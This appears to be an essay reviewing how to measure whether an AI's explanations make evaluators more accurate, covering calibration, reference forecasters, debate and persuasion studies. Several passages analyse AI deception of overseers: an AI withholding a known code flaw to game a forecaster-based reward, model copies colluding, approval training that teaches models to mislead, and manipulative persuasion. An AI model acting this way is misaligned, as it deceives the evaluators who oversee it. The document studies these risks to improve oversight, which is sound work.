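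Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model on much harder questions. They asked the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of resolving. The model estimated its chance of success on each before attempting it. Removing problems that were badly stated or already solved left 87. The model's average estimate was 0.617, but it solved only 9, or about 10 percent. Its Brier penalty was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. Someone who knew the overall success rate and gave 0.10 to every problem would have scored about 0.09.

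The model's ratings were still informative. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 0.75 or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure about 71 percent of the time. So a mathematician could use the ratings to decide which problems to give the model, but should not adopt them as their own probabilities. The model rated eight problems between 0.80 and 0.89, with an average of 0.825, and solved three. Moving an evaluator from 0.10 to 0.825 on those eight would have reduced accuracy by about 0.13 on average, whereas moving them to about 0.375 would have improved it.

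This is a severe test because the model picked problems that looked solvable to it, which favours those where it had overestimated itself. Some of the problems were also closely related. The test measures the model's predictions of its own success, which may be less accurate than the probabilities it gives for finished work. But evaluators often face similar selection, since an AI usually submits the work it is most confident about.

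On some questions, an AI's confidence doesn't even rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a narrow task about an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether a particular answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a high number mostly reflected which model had produced it. The paper also cites evidence that supervised training on example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence, while methods that optimize a reward tend to produce overconfidence. That fits the worry that training on raters' approval makes a model too confident in its own work.

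*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviewed the public documentation of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It argues that researchers often introduce new models without measuring whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy, although the standard measures need only a confidence score for each example and a record of whether the answer was correct.

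### When the AI helps to assess its own record

For large amounts of difficult work, a developer may want to use another copy of the AI to supply those verdicts on correctness. This creates a second circularity. Suppose an AI gives 0.90 to each of 100 claims and only 70 are true. A copy of it checks them and recognizes all the true ones, but it shares the original's weaknesses and also accepts 20 of the 30 false ones. The record then lists 90 of the 100 claims as true, so the AI looks perfectly calibrated. Moving evaluators from 0.60 to 0.90 appears to produce an average gain of +0.09, when the real figure is −0.03.

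*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) names a bias that would have this effect. Using a different model as the checker helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. A developer can measure the problem by having people investigate a random sample of the claims the checker accepted. In this example, 20 of the 90 accepted claims are false, so a sample of 45 would contain about 10 false ones.

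Khaitan and colleagues faced this problem in their own study. A separate instance of the model first checked the assumptions and calculations in the model's claimed solutions. They then relied on Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal mathematical proof without depending on any model's judgment. That removes most of the circularity, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture, and they used models for this too. One model translated the Lean statements back into English, and another compared the translation with the source. This procedure caught two real discrepancies in an earlier draft.

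Lean's library lacks some of the geometry needed for the harder proofs, so the formal versions assume certain facts. Two of the model's other answers worked only because the written questions left out conditions. Both were correct for the questions as written, so checking the proofs could not have revealed the problem. Khaitan and colleagues counted them as failures because they didn't solve the problems the original mathematicians had meant to pose.

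## Can an independent forecaster stand in for the truth?

A developer who trusts neither the AI's credence nor the evaluator's can calculate the expected accuracy gain from a reference forecaster's credence in the claim, r. The forecaster may be a person, another model or a panel. Under the Brier rule, the expected gain is (q₁ − q₀)(2r − q₀ − q₁). In the code example, the forecaster's credence is 0.70, so the expected gain is −0.03. A forecaster who gains nothing from the merge has less reason than the AI to overrate the code, but can still be wrong about it.

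### How much a forecasting error matters

Let p be the right probability, which one can think of as the share of similar code changes that turn out to be sound. Subtracting the expected gain under p from the expected gain under r gives the error in the calculated gain:

error = 2(q₁ − q₀)(r − p).

For the move from 0.60 to 0.90, a forecaster who is off by 0.10 misestimates the expected gain by 0.06, which is enough to change its sign. If 80 percent of such changes are sound, the explanation has an expected gain of +0.03, but a forecaster who estimates 70 percent would calculate −0.03.

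The sign is wrong only when r and p are on opposite sides of the threshold, which under the Brier rule is the midpoint of the move. A rough forecast is therefore good enough when the right probability is far from the midpoint, but even a careful forecast may get the sign wrong when the right probability is close to it.

Because the error is proportional to r − p, random mistakes cancel out over many cases, but mistakes that correlate with the AI's influence don't. Suppose 70 percent of code changes are sound, whether or not their comments are tidy, but the forecaster gives 0.80 to those with tidy comments and 0.60 to the rest. If half the changes have tidy comments, the forecaster is right on average. But if the AI raises the evaluator's probability from 0.60 to 0.90 only when the comments are tidy, the calculated gain for those changes is +0.03 and the real one is −0.03. An AI rewarded with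 the calculated gain has an incentive to find out what the forecaster overrates and to argue hardest in those cases.

### What should the forecaster see?

The developer also has to decide whether to show the forecaster the AI's evidence. Suppose the AI runs a test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time and honestly reports the result to the evaluator, who starts at 0.60. The next table compares two forecasters who both start at 0.70, one who doesn't see the result and one who does.

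| Result | Evaluator's new credence | Gain according to a forecaster who hasn't seen it | Credence of a forecaster who has seen it | Gain according to that forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.857 | −0.015 | 0.903 | +0.090 |
| Fail | 0.273 | −0.173 | 0.368 | +0.044 |

Judged by the first forecaster's probability, the evaluator becomes less accurate whatever the test shows. Yet before the test, the same forecaster would expect a gain of about 0.073 from a policy of running it and reporting the result. The negative figures appear because the developer uses a probability formed without the result to judge a change in the evaluator's credence that the result justified. In general, a forecaster who hasn't seen the AI's evidence will underrate an AI that knows more than the forecaster does.

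Showing the forecaster everything creates the opposite problem. If the AI's explanation is persuasive but worthless, it may persuade the forecaster too. If it raises the forecaster's probability from 0.70 to 0.90, the forecaster will report a gain of +0.09, when the real figure is still −0.03. Even a much smaller shift would make the reported gain positive. The explanation moved the evaluator by 0.30, but it only has to move the forecaster by a little over 0.05, just past the midpoint of 0.75.

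One compromise is to give the forecaster the code and test logs but not the AI's argument. This removes the effect of tone and rhetoric, but the AI can still choose which logs exist, as with the AI that reruns a test until it passes. A forecaster who can run new tests depends less on those logs, but the developer then pays for a second code review. Another option is to ask the forecaster only about policies, before any evidence comes in. This works if the forecaster knows how the AI produces its evidence.

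### Panels and shared mistakes

The calculated gain is linear in r, so averaging the gains that several forecasters expect gives the same answer as averaging their credences first. How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Suppose the error in each forecaster's credence has a standard deviation of 0.10, which produces an error in the calculated gain with a standard deviation of 0.06. Averaging ten forecasters whose errors are independent reduces the latter to 0.019. If the errors of any two have a correlation of one half, it falls only to 0.044, and adding more forecasters can't bring it below 0.042.

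Language models trained on much the same text may well overlook the same kinds of bug, so ten of them could be little more informative than one. If they also share training data with the AI that wrote the code, their mistakes will tend to favour the AI. In the extreme case, the forecaster is a copy of the AI that has seen the same evidence, so r equals the AI's credence and the developer gets the same answer as by asking the AI.

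A panel's members can also have overlapping information, which affects how the developer should combine their forecasts. In an example from *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), a coin lands heads either 80 or 20 percent of the time, with equal prior probability. Two forecasters each flip it once in private and then predict a public flip. A forecaster who saw heads will say 0.68. If both say 0.68 after separate flips, they have seen two heads between them, and the best forecast is about 0.76. If they had both watched the same flip, the best forecast would still be 0.68. In the code example, setting r to 0.76 would give the explanation a gain of about +0.01, while setting it to 0.68 would give −0.04. A developer who gets 0.68 from two models therefore has to know what information each one had, which is hard to establish with language models.

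### Scoring against another forecast

Witkowski and colleagues wanted to score forecasts before the outcome is known. Their quadratic proxy scoring rule, restated as a penalty, is (q − r)², where q is a credence and the reference forecast r replaces the outcome, 1 or 0. When the evaluator moves from q₀ to q₁, the reduction in this penalty equals the gain that the reference forecaster expects, so their results apply directly to the method discussed here.

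They prove that the rule is strictly proper if and only if the reference forecast is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average, whatever that probability is. Any particular forecast can still be far off. Unbiasedness is also the condition under which the error formula averages to zero for a move that doesn't depend on the forecaster's mistakes.

An AI that knows something the forecaster doesn't will not regard the forecast as unbiased. Suppose the AI has found a serious flaw, so its credence in the code is 0.05, and it expects a forecaster who can't see the flaw to say 0.70. If it tells the evaluator about the flaw and the evaluator moves from 0.60 to 0.05, the reward is −0.41. It would do best by moving the evaluator to 0.70, for a reward of +0.01. So the developer would be rewarding the AI for keeping quiet about the flaw. Witkowski and colleagues note that forecasters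 could exploit a biased reference only if they knew the bias, which they think is perhaps unlikely. That seems reasonable for people in a tournament, but an AI that receives this reward thousands of times in training has much more opportunity to learn the bias.

They tested the rule on data from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, with 426 forecasters and 98 questions. The reference was the forecasters' average, pushed towards 0 or 1. If the average is m, the reference is m²/(m² + (1 − m)²), so an average of 0.70 becomes 0.84. (In the code example, that adjustment alone would change the verdict from −0.03 to +0.06.) They then took pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions and checked how often the rule identified the better one. They estimate that with 30 questions, it chose correctly about 73 percent of the time. The validation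 score, which used the actual outcomes of 30 questions, was right about 82 percent of the time. With four questions or fewer, the reference forecasts did slightly better than outcomes, presumably because so few outcomes are a very noisy measure of skill.

This is a good result for a method that doesn't use the truth. But nobody in the tournament was trying to score well against the reference, so the test shows how the rule performs as a measurement, not as a reward.

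### Paying forecasters when no outcome will come

The reference forecaster also needs a reason to work hard, which is difficult to provide if nobody will find out whether the claim was true. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into separate groups and paying each forecaster for predicting the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to work out the answer carefully can best predict its median by doing the same.

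The weakness is that forecasters can earn the same reward by agreeing in other ways. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if all three give the same number. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three give the same one of these answers, none of them gains by switching. Further assumptions rule out the lazy answers: Anna always does the work, the others know that somebody does, the prize is large enough to be worth the effort, and everyone who does the work expects other diligent forecasters to reach the same answer.

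They also list reasons forecasters might not report their real beliefs. A forecaster might expect the other group to be biased and copy the bias. Some will be lazy, and friends on opposite teams might collude. The problem most relevant to code review is private information. If you alone have noticed a subtle flaw, you do best to ignore it, because the other group will forecast as though it weren't there. They propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding what you found, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5 percent. With a team of five, it would be 59 percent.

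In their first study, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the two incentivized groups were practically equal, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group scored against superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored against outcomes.

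The second study comes closer to the intended use. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many lives each of 13 policies would save from COVID-19 in the United States, and each team was paid according to the other's median. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' median estimate of total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, while the official count was nearly 379,000. Agreement between separate teams is some evidence that the forecasters took the task seriously, but it can't reveal a mistake they all make. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though on average they put the difference at 15 percent.

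*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends the method for long-range questions that are hard to score objectively, and "will a flaw in this code surface within ten years?" is such a question. But its assumptions are harder to defend when the panel is made up of language models. Copies of one model can collude without communicating, since the same shortcut will lead each of them to the same number.

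### The evaluator's later judgment

Instead of a third party's opinion, the developer could use the evaluator's own later opinion, formed with more time and evidence. Suppose the evaluator reads the code for a day after hearing the explanation and settles at 0.50. Then r is 0.50, and the gain from the move to 0.90 is −0.15. The calculated gain will equal the real one on average if the later credence takes account of everything the explanation conveyed and is well calibrated in the cases where the AI exerted its influence, even if the evaluator never reaches certainty.

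Having to spend a day reading for every explanation would defeat the purpose of having an AI explain things, so proposals of this kind try to predict what the evaluator would conclude after that reading. In *Of arguments and wagers*, Paul Christiano (2014) imagines two experts, Alice and Bob, who disagree about something that Judy has no time to study. They bet on what Judy would believe if she heard the arguments. If both will risk $2 to win $1, Judy can take the other side of both bets, collect $2 from the loser, pay the winner $1 and keep $1. She raises the stakes until either the experts' odds nearly meet, and she can use those odds without hearing the arguments, or her profit pays for the time it takes to listen.

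The same procedure applies to any claim made along the way. If Bob lies about the number of trees in North America, Alice can challenge his figure for one country, then for one region, until they are arguing about a single hill. To prevent either of them from winning by redefining a claim, Christiano lets Judy use facts she has learned but requires her to interpret each claim as she would have at the beginning.

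Christiano says explicitly that the bets are about Judy's future beliefs, not the facts, and the two can differ even if the experts predict her perfectly. Suppose 60 percent of code changes are sound, and on reflection Judy would accept all of those and half of the flawed ones. The correct probability that she accepts a change is then 80 percent. The explanation that moved the evaluator from 0.60 to 0.90 has a gain of +0.03 if r is 0.80, but −0.09 if r is 0.60, the actual share of sound changes.

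A commenter objected that on anything more complicated than a yes-or-no question, Alice and Bob could cooperate to mislead Judy, which would be especially worrying if they were AIs. Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth, and that in general it relies on enough experts wanting to do so. He agreed that it fails even on a yes-or-no question if both experts want Judy to say yes. For an AI's evaluator, this means the later judgment is a useful reference only if something besides the AI and others like it will have shaped it.

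Evan Hubinger's proposal in *AI safety via market making* also relies on predicting where a person's opinion will settle, and that opinion may be wrong. In one commenter's example, a person who can't add up a hundred numbers gets help from the model that supplies the arguments. The model tells the person that it picked two of the numbers at random, that they were 20 and 30, and that the total is therefore about 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest, and the total is about 1,000. Hubinger answered that a further argument could expose the trick, so the model would gain nothing from it in the long run. The commenter replied that this works only if the person has time to read all the necessary arguments.

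Hubinger also wants to let the arguing model catch lies by questioning earlier versions of itself and inspecting their internal workings. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a toy version of the basic scheme. Open-weight models could play both parts, but the training steps were still missing. Holmes says the work does not evaluate whether the proposal is effective.

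Lasting influence is a problem for any scheme that uses the later judgment. Suppose the evaluator would have settled at 0.70 without the AI. If a little more than a sixth of the original shift of 0.30 survives a day's reading, the later credence will be above 0.75 and the explanation will pass. The developer could have some evaluators study the code without hearing the explanation, then compare the two groups' final credences. But a lasting difference might come from something true that evaluators learned only from the explanation.

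### Could AI forecasters serve as the reference?

Human superforecasters are too slow and expensive for this job. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, hiring a team for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so nobody will do it for every code change. Whether AI systems can replace them has been debated in 2026, and the answer has changed quickly.

The older results favoured people. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots did worse than professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus in each of the four quarters up to mid-2025, and by a wider margin in the last quarter than in the first. In February, Metaculus (2026) still ranked its professionals ahead of AI, and projected that AI would overtake its general community of forecasters by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

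In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI models had probably closed the gap with superforecasters. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench tests forecasters on the probabilities they give for events that haven't happened yet, with some questions taken from prediction markets and others generated from databases. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, with people third and fourth.

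Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares AIs with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' work, but the criticism is fair. On the other hand, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* noted about an earlier round that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters, which is harder to beat than a typical member of the group. The Cup doesn't rely on an old baseline. Still, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches. The safest reading is that the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people on questions of this kind.

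*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a more serious doubt about using a reference forecaster. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters are given the current market price. By 11 August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 had scored worse than the market price, and none had reliably beaten it. The two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median. A forecaster can therefore score well on these questions without adding anything to the price it was given. Similarly, a developer who shows the reference forecaster the AI's credence of 0.95 risks getting much the same number back.

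The contests are also mostly about public events, where a forecaster can search the news and look up how often similar things have happened. For a new piece of code, there is less news to search and there are fewer similar cases to look up. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. It adds that researchers in the field think AI forecasters are still behind top superforecasters on these questions. That weakness matters if the developer wants to know what the evaluator would have concluded without the AI's help.

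Developers can wipe an AI forecaster's memory and run it again on the same question with different information, which no one can do with a person. Hindustan Times describes this as a way for companies to improve their bots. A developer could also use it to compare the forecaster's credence with and without the AI's explanation. If the credence is 0.90 with the explanation and 0.70 without it, the explanation has moved the forecaster two thirds as much as it moved the evaluator. The forecaster could then try to verify the claims that made the difference, starting with whether the AI ran the tests it cites.

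## What can be measured once the truth is known?

A developer who eventually learns which claims were true doesn't need a reference forecaster. For each claim, the developer records the evaluator's credence before and after the AI's influence, waits for the answer, and calculates the realised accuracy gain. The average of these gains estimates the expected gain under the actual frequencies of the cases, so p doesn't have to come from anyone's beliefs.

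In the code example, moving the evaluator from 0.60 to 0.90 gains 0.15 if the change is sound and loses 0.45 if it is flawed. If 80 out of 100 such changes turn out to be sound, the average gain is

(80 × 0.15 − 20 × 0.45)/100 = 0.03,

however sure the AI was of each one.

The average also reflects how well the AI chooses when to be persuasive. Suppose it moves the evaluator to 0.90 on 76 of the 80 sound changes and only 4 of the 20 flawed ones, and leaves the evaluator at 0.60 on the rest. The average gain is then 0.096, more than three times as large. The developer can measure this without knowing how the AI tells sound changes from flawed ones.

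### How many cases does it take?

Individual gains vary too much for a few cases to give a reliable estimate of the average. In the first example, every realised gain is either +0.15 or −0.45, and the standard deviation is 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.24, eight times the mean of 0.03. The standard error, which measures how far an observed average typically falls from the long-run one, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases. A common rule of thumb for ruling out chance is that the mean should be two standard errors from zero. Here that requires a standard error of 0.015, and therefore (0.24/0.015)² = 256 cases.

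With 256 cases, the developer still has only about a 50 percent chance of passing that test, because the observed average is as likely to land below 0.03 as above it. For an 80 percent chance, the developer needs about 500 cases.

The next table repeats the calculation for other frequencies.

| Share of changes that are sound | Average gain | Standard deviation | Cases for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
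| 60% | −0.09 | 0.29 | 43 |
| 70% | −0.03 | 0.27 | 336 |
| 76% | +0.006 | 0.26 | about 7,300 |
| 80% | +0.03 | 0.24 | 256 |
| 90% | +0.09 | 0.18 | 16 |

In general, the number is 4p(1 − p)/(p − m)², where p is the share of true claims and m is the midpoint of the move. The size of the move cancels out because a larger move around the same midpoint increases the average gain and the noise by the same factor. So a developer can quickly detect an AI that is doing a lot of good or harm, but needs a great deal of data when the share of true claims is close to the midpoint.

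These figures assume that the cases are independent. If the 256 changes came from 16 projects, with 16 changes each and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes in the same project, they would provide only about as much information as 100 independent cases, and the developer would need 640 changes instead of 256.

Researchers can avoid the noise by asking questions with known odds. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65. Participants saw 21 of the cards and made a guess, then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could revise their guess. Because the researchers had built the piles, they could compare each guess with the best possible guess, regardless of which card was drawn. If 52 of the 65 cards are red, moving someone from 0.60 to 0.90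 has an expected gain of exactly 0.03, which researchers can calculate without drawing 256 cards.

The game also showed that good calibration doesn't guarantee good influence. Three groups of about 100 people had the same perfectly calibrated AI but saw differently chosen cards. In one group, participants tended to see too few red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's figure suggested, and too many when it was less red. Among participants whose first guess was wrong, those in this group were less likely to end with the right one than those in the other two groups, by an estimated 15 percentage points or more.

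### Persuaders who argue for right and wrong answers

Some experiments on AI influence use questions with an answer key. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 888 people each took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, covering trivia, common illusions and forecasts. They earned money for correct answers. Among the participants, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding.

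| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2 percent right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for a falsehood. In a follow-up with partly different questions, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy from 75.3 to 83.6 percent when arguing for the truth and lowered it to 57.8 percent when arguing for a falsehood.

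Claude's effect on accuracy depends on how often it argues for the right answer, so these results don't give a single figure for it. The researchers set this at half the time, which makes the average effect slightly negative. On their figures, Claude's influence would raise accuracy on average if it argued for the right answer more than about 55 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's would if it did so more than about 68 percent of the time. The break-even points could differ in practice, because the researchers warned participants that the help might be misleading, and people would probably resist less if they expected an adviser to be right.

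As participants learned to resist, Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success at arguing for right ones didn't fall significantly. After participants had kept a correct answer with at least 80 percent confidence while Claude argued against it, they went along with Claude 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. Human persuaders didn't lose influence in this way. An average over the first ten questions may therefore overstate the damage a deceptive AI would do over a longer period, at least if people can sometimes detect the deception.

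Percent correct is a coarser measure than the Brier penalty because it depends only on whether someone's credence is above or below 0.5. An evaluator who moves from 0.60 to 0.90 gives the same answer both times, so their score doesn't change. Someone who moves from 0.49 to 0.51 in a true claim goes from wrong to right, even though their Brier penalty falls by only 0.02. A study that reports percent correct can therefore miss an AI that makes evaluators overconfident in answers they had already chosen.

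### Judges of AI debates

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who is right. Researchers often compare this with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assigned to it. The assigned answer is right about half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate and consultancy on people with strong views. They recruited 34 people who held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. In 896 sessions, split equally between the two methods, the participants judged factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to relevant sources.

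| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The paper's larger figure for mainstream judges, 15.2 points, is the gap between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Half of that gap exists because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

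Rahman and colleagues also calculated a Brier score from judges' final confidence. It was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always stating 50 percent confidence would have scored 0.25. Taken as probabilities, the judges' answers were therefore worse than this baseline after consultancy and only slightly better after debate.

As in the quiz, the average for consultancy combines two large, opposite effects. The paper reports results separately for consultants that were right and wrong, and for judges who initially agreed and disagreed with them. When the two groups of judges are combined, accuracy rose from 62 to 84 percent when the consultant argued for the truth, and fell from 61 to 37 percent when it argued for a falsehood. If both effects stayed the same, a consultant that was right three quarters of the time would raise accuracy by about 11 points on average, more than debate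 did. The experiment shows that debate is better than an adviser that is right half the time, but many real AI systems are right much more often on the questions people ask them.

For a newer experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten less familiar scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the 507 participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each person took part in only one session, which avoids correlated answers from the same judge. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one statement or both.

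Among people who answered the same question before and after judging a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With consultancy, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change well within the range of chance, but people became more confident. The debate group was ten points less accurate than the consultancy group before anyone had read an argument, so the groups' final scores differ by only about 9 points, while their changes in accuracy differ by about 19. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80, so the standard error of the difference in final scores is nearly 8 points. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but debate's advantage over consultancy is much less certain.

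People who were confident after a debate were more often right. In the pooled sample, 61 percent of all judgments were correct, compared with 75 percent of those with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Carro and colleagues see confidence as a way to decide which judgments to keep. If one treats the ratings as probabilities, though, the most confident judges were still too confident by at least 10 points on average.

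Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they used language models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85 to 79 percent, a decline just short of statistical significance. These models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so most could gain little accuracy from the debate and could lose more if a false argument convinced them. A developer who uses models as evaluators can't assume that an influence that helps people will also help models.

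### When the adviser is usually right

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied an AI, GPT-4, that gave its own answers, which were right 75 percent of the time. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants stated a probability, saw the AI's answer, revised the probability, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online before giving a final one. The researchers told them the AI was right most of the time, but not always. Half of the participants also received the AI's suggestions about what to research.

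Participants became more accurate overall. In the group without research suggestions, the odds they gave to the correct answer rose by a factor of about 3.2 on average, which would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.76. Final answers were right 74 percent of the time in that group and 73 percent in the group with suggestions. Participants would have been right about as often if they had accepted every answer the AI gave.

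The research was supposed to reveal the AI's mistakes, but participants became more confident in its wrong answers after doing it, though less so than in its right ones. When they found no contradicting evidence, many took that as confirmation. One explained that "more often than not, AI is correct". In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who could question GPT-3.5 freely were right only 69 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5 alone was right 75 percent of the time.

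A positive accuracy gain can therefore come from deference alone. An evaluator who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 75 percent of the time may become much more accurate, but their approval is useless as a reward because good and bad answers both receive it. Recchia and colleagues argue that tests of oversight methods should include a comparison with an adviser that chooses its own answers. They knew of no published experiment where an oversight method had beaten that baseline with human judges and a leading model as the adviser. To find out whether evaluators are doing more than deferring, a developer has to look separately at the cases where the AI was wrong.

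### Can training on approval make evaluators worse?

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models with rewards designed to imitate human approval, then asked people to check the models' work. For reading comprehension, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

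Training made people approve of the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often but made the outputs hardly any more correct. Evaluators of the programs misjudged them 31.3 percent of the time before training and 45.7 percent afterwards. In one of the reading experiments, evaluators accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers before training and 65.1 percent afterwards.

The evaluators also reported their confidence, but the bonuses make those reports unsuitable for calculating a Brier gain. In the programming task, a correct judgment paid $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75 percent confidence. An incorrect judgment paid $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75 percent, and "unsure" paid $2. An evaluator who was 60 percent confident in their judgment would expect $5.80 from claiming certainty, $3.20 from claiming 75 percent and $2 from "unsure". Claiming certainty pays the most on average even for someone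 who is guessing. Wen and colleagues say that they wanted to discourage people from choosing the middle option, and that readers should not treat the reported confidence as true probabilities.

Later work has also cast doubt on the main results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but the increases in error that Wen and colleagues measured are now weak evidence that ordinary training leads models to mislead people.

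### Belief change without an answer key

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published in March 2026, is much larger than any of these experiments, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, but its measures of belief change don't show whether beliefs became more accurate. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking with Gemini 3 Pro or reading flip cards. The researchers recorded whether each person's belief had grown stronger in the direction the AI was arguing for, or had crossed 50 to the AI's side.

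Most of the questions had no correct answer. In the finance task, participants divided imaginary money between two invented funds. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements, and in the policy task they gave their opinion of a proposal. The researchers used invented products partly because it would be unethical to cause participants real harm. They could still have asked about facts stated in the materials, such as which supplement was more likely to leave people groggy in the morning, and checked whether the conversation made participants' answers more or less accurate.

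The study does provide evidence against using the AI's methods as a substitute for measuring outcomes. In the policy task, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies when the researchers had told it to, and in 8.8 percent when they had only given it a hidden goal. Yet people's beliefs about the policies didn't change significantly more often in the first case. If tactics are a poor guide to whether people change their minds, they are probably also a poor guide to whether people become more accurate.

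### Which questions get an answer?

Averaging realised gains removes everyone's beliefs from the calculation, but the result describes only the cases that someone resolved. Suppose 40 percent of an AI's claims about its code resolve, and 90 percent of those are true. Moving the evaluator from 0.60 to 0.90 on these claims gives an average gain of +0.09. The average over all claims would be about +0.13 if all the unresolved claims were true, and about −0.23 if they were all false. Collecting more claims would not narrow this range if the same share resolved. Even if every resolved claim were true, more than 75 percent of all claims would have to resolve before the developer could be sure of a positive average without assumptions about the rest.

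How claims are resolved can also bias the average. A serious flaw may crash the program, but no single event shows that a program has no serious flaw. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes, of which 800 are sound, and the real average gain is +0.03. Half of the 200 flawed changes cause visible problems within a year. If the team counts every change that hasn't caused a problem as sound, 90 percent appear to be sound, and the average gain appears to be +0.09. If the team instead counts only the changes that someone has investigated, which are the 100 that caused problems and 50 others that proved sound, only a third appear to be sound, and the average gain appears to be −0.25.

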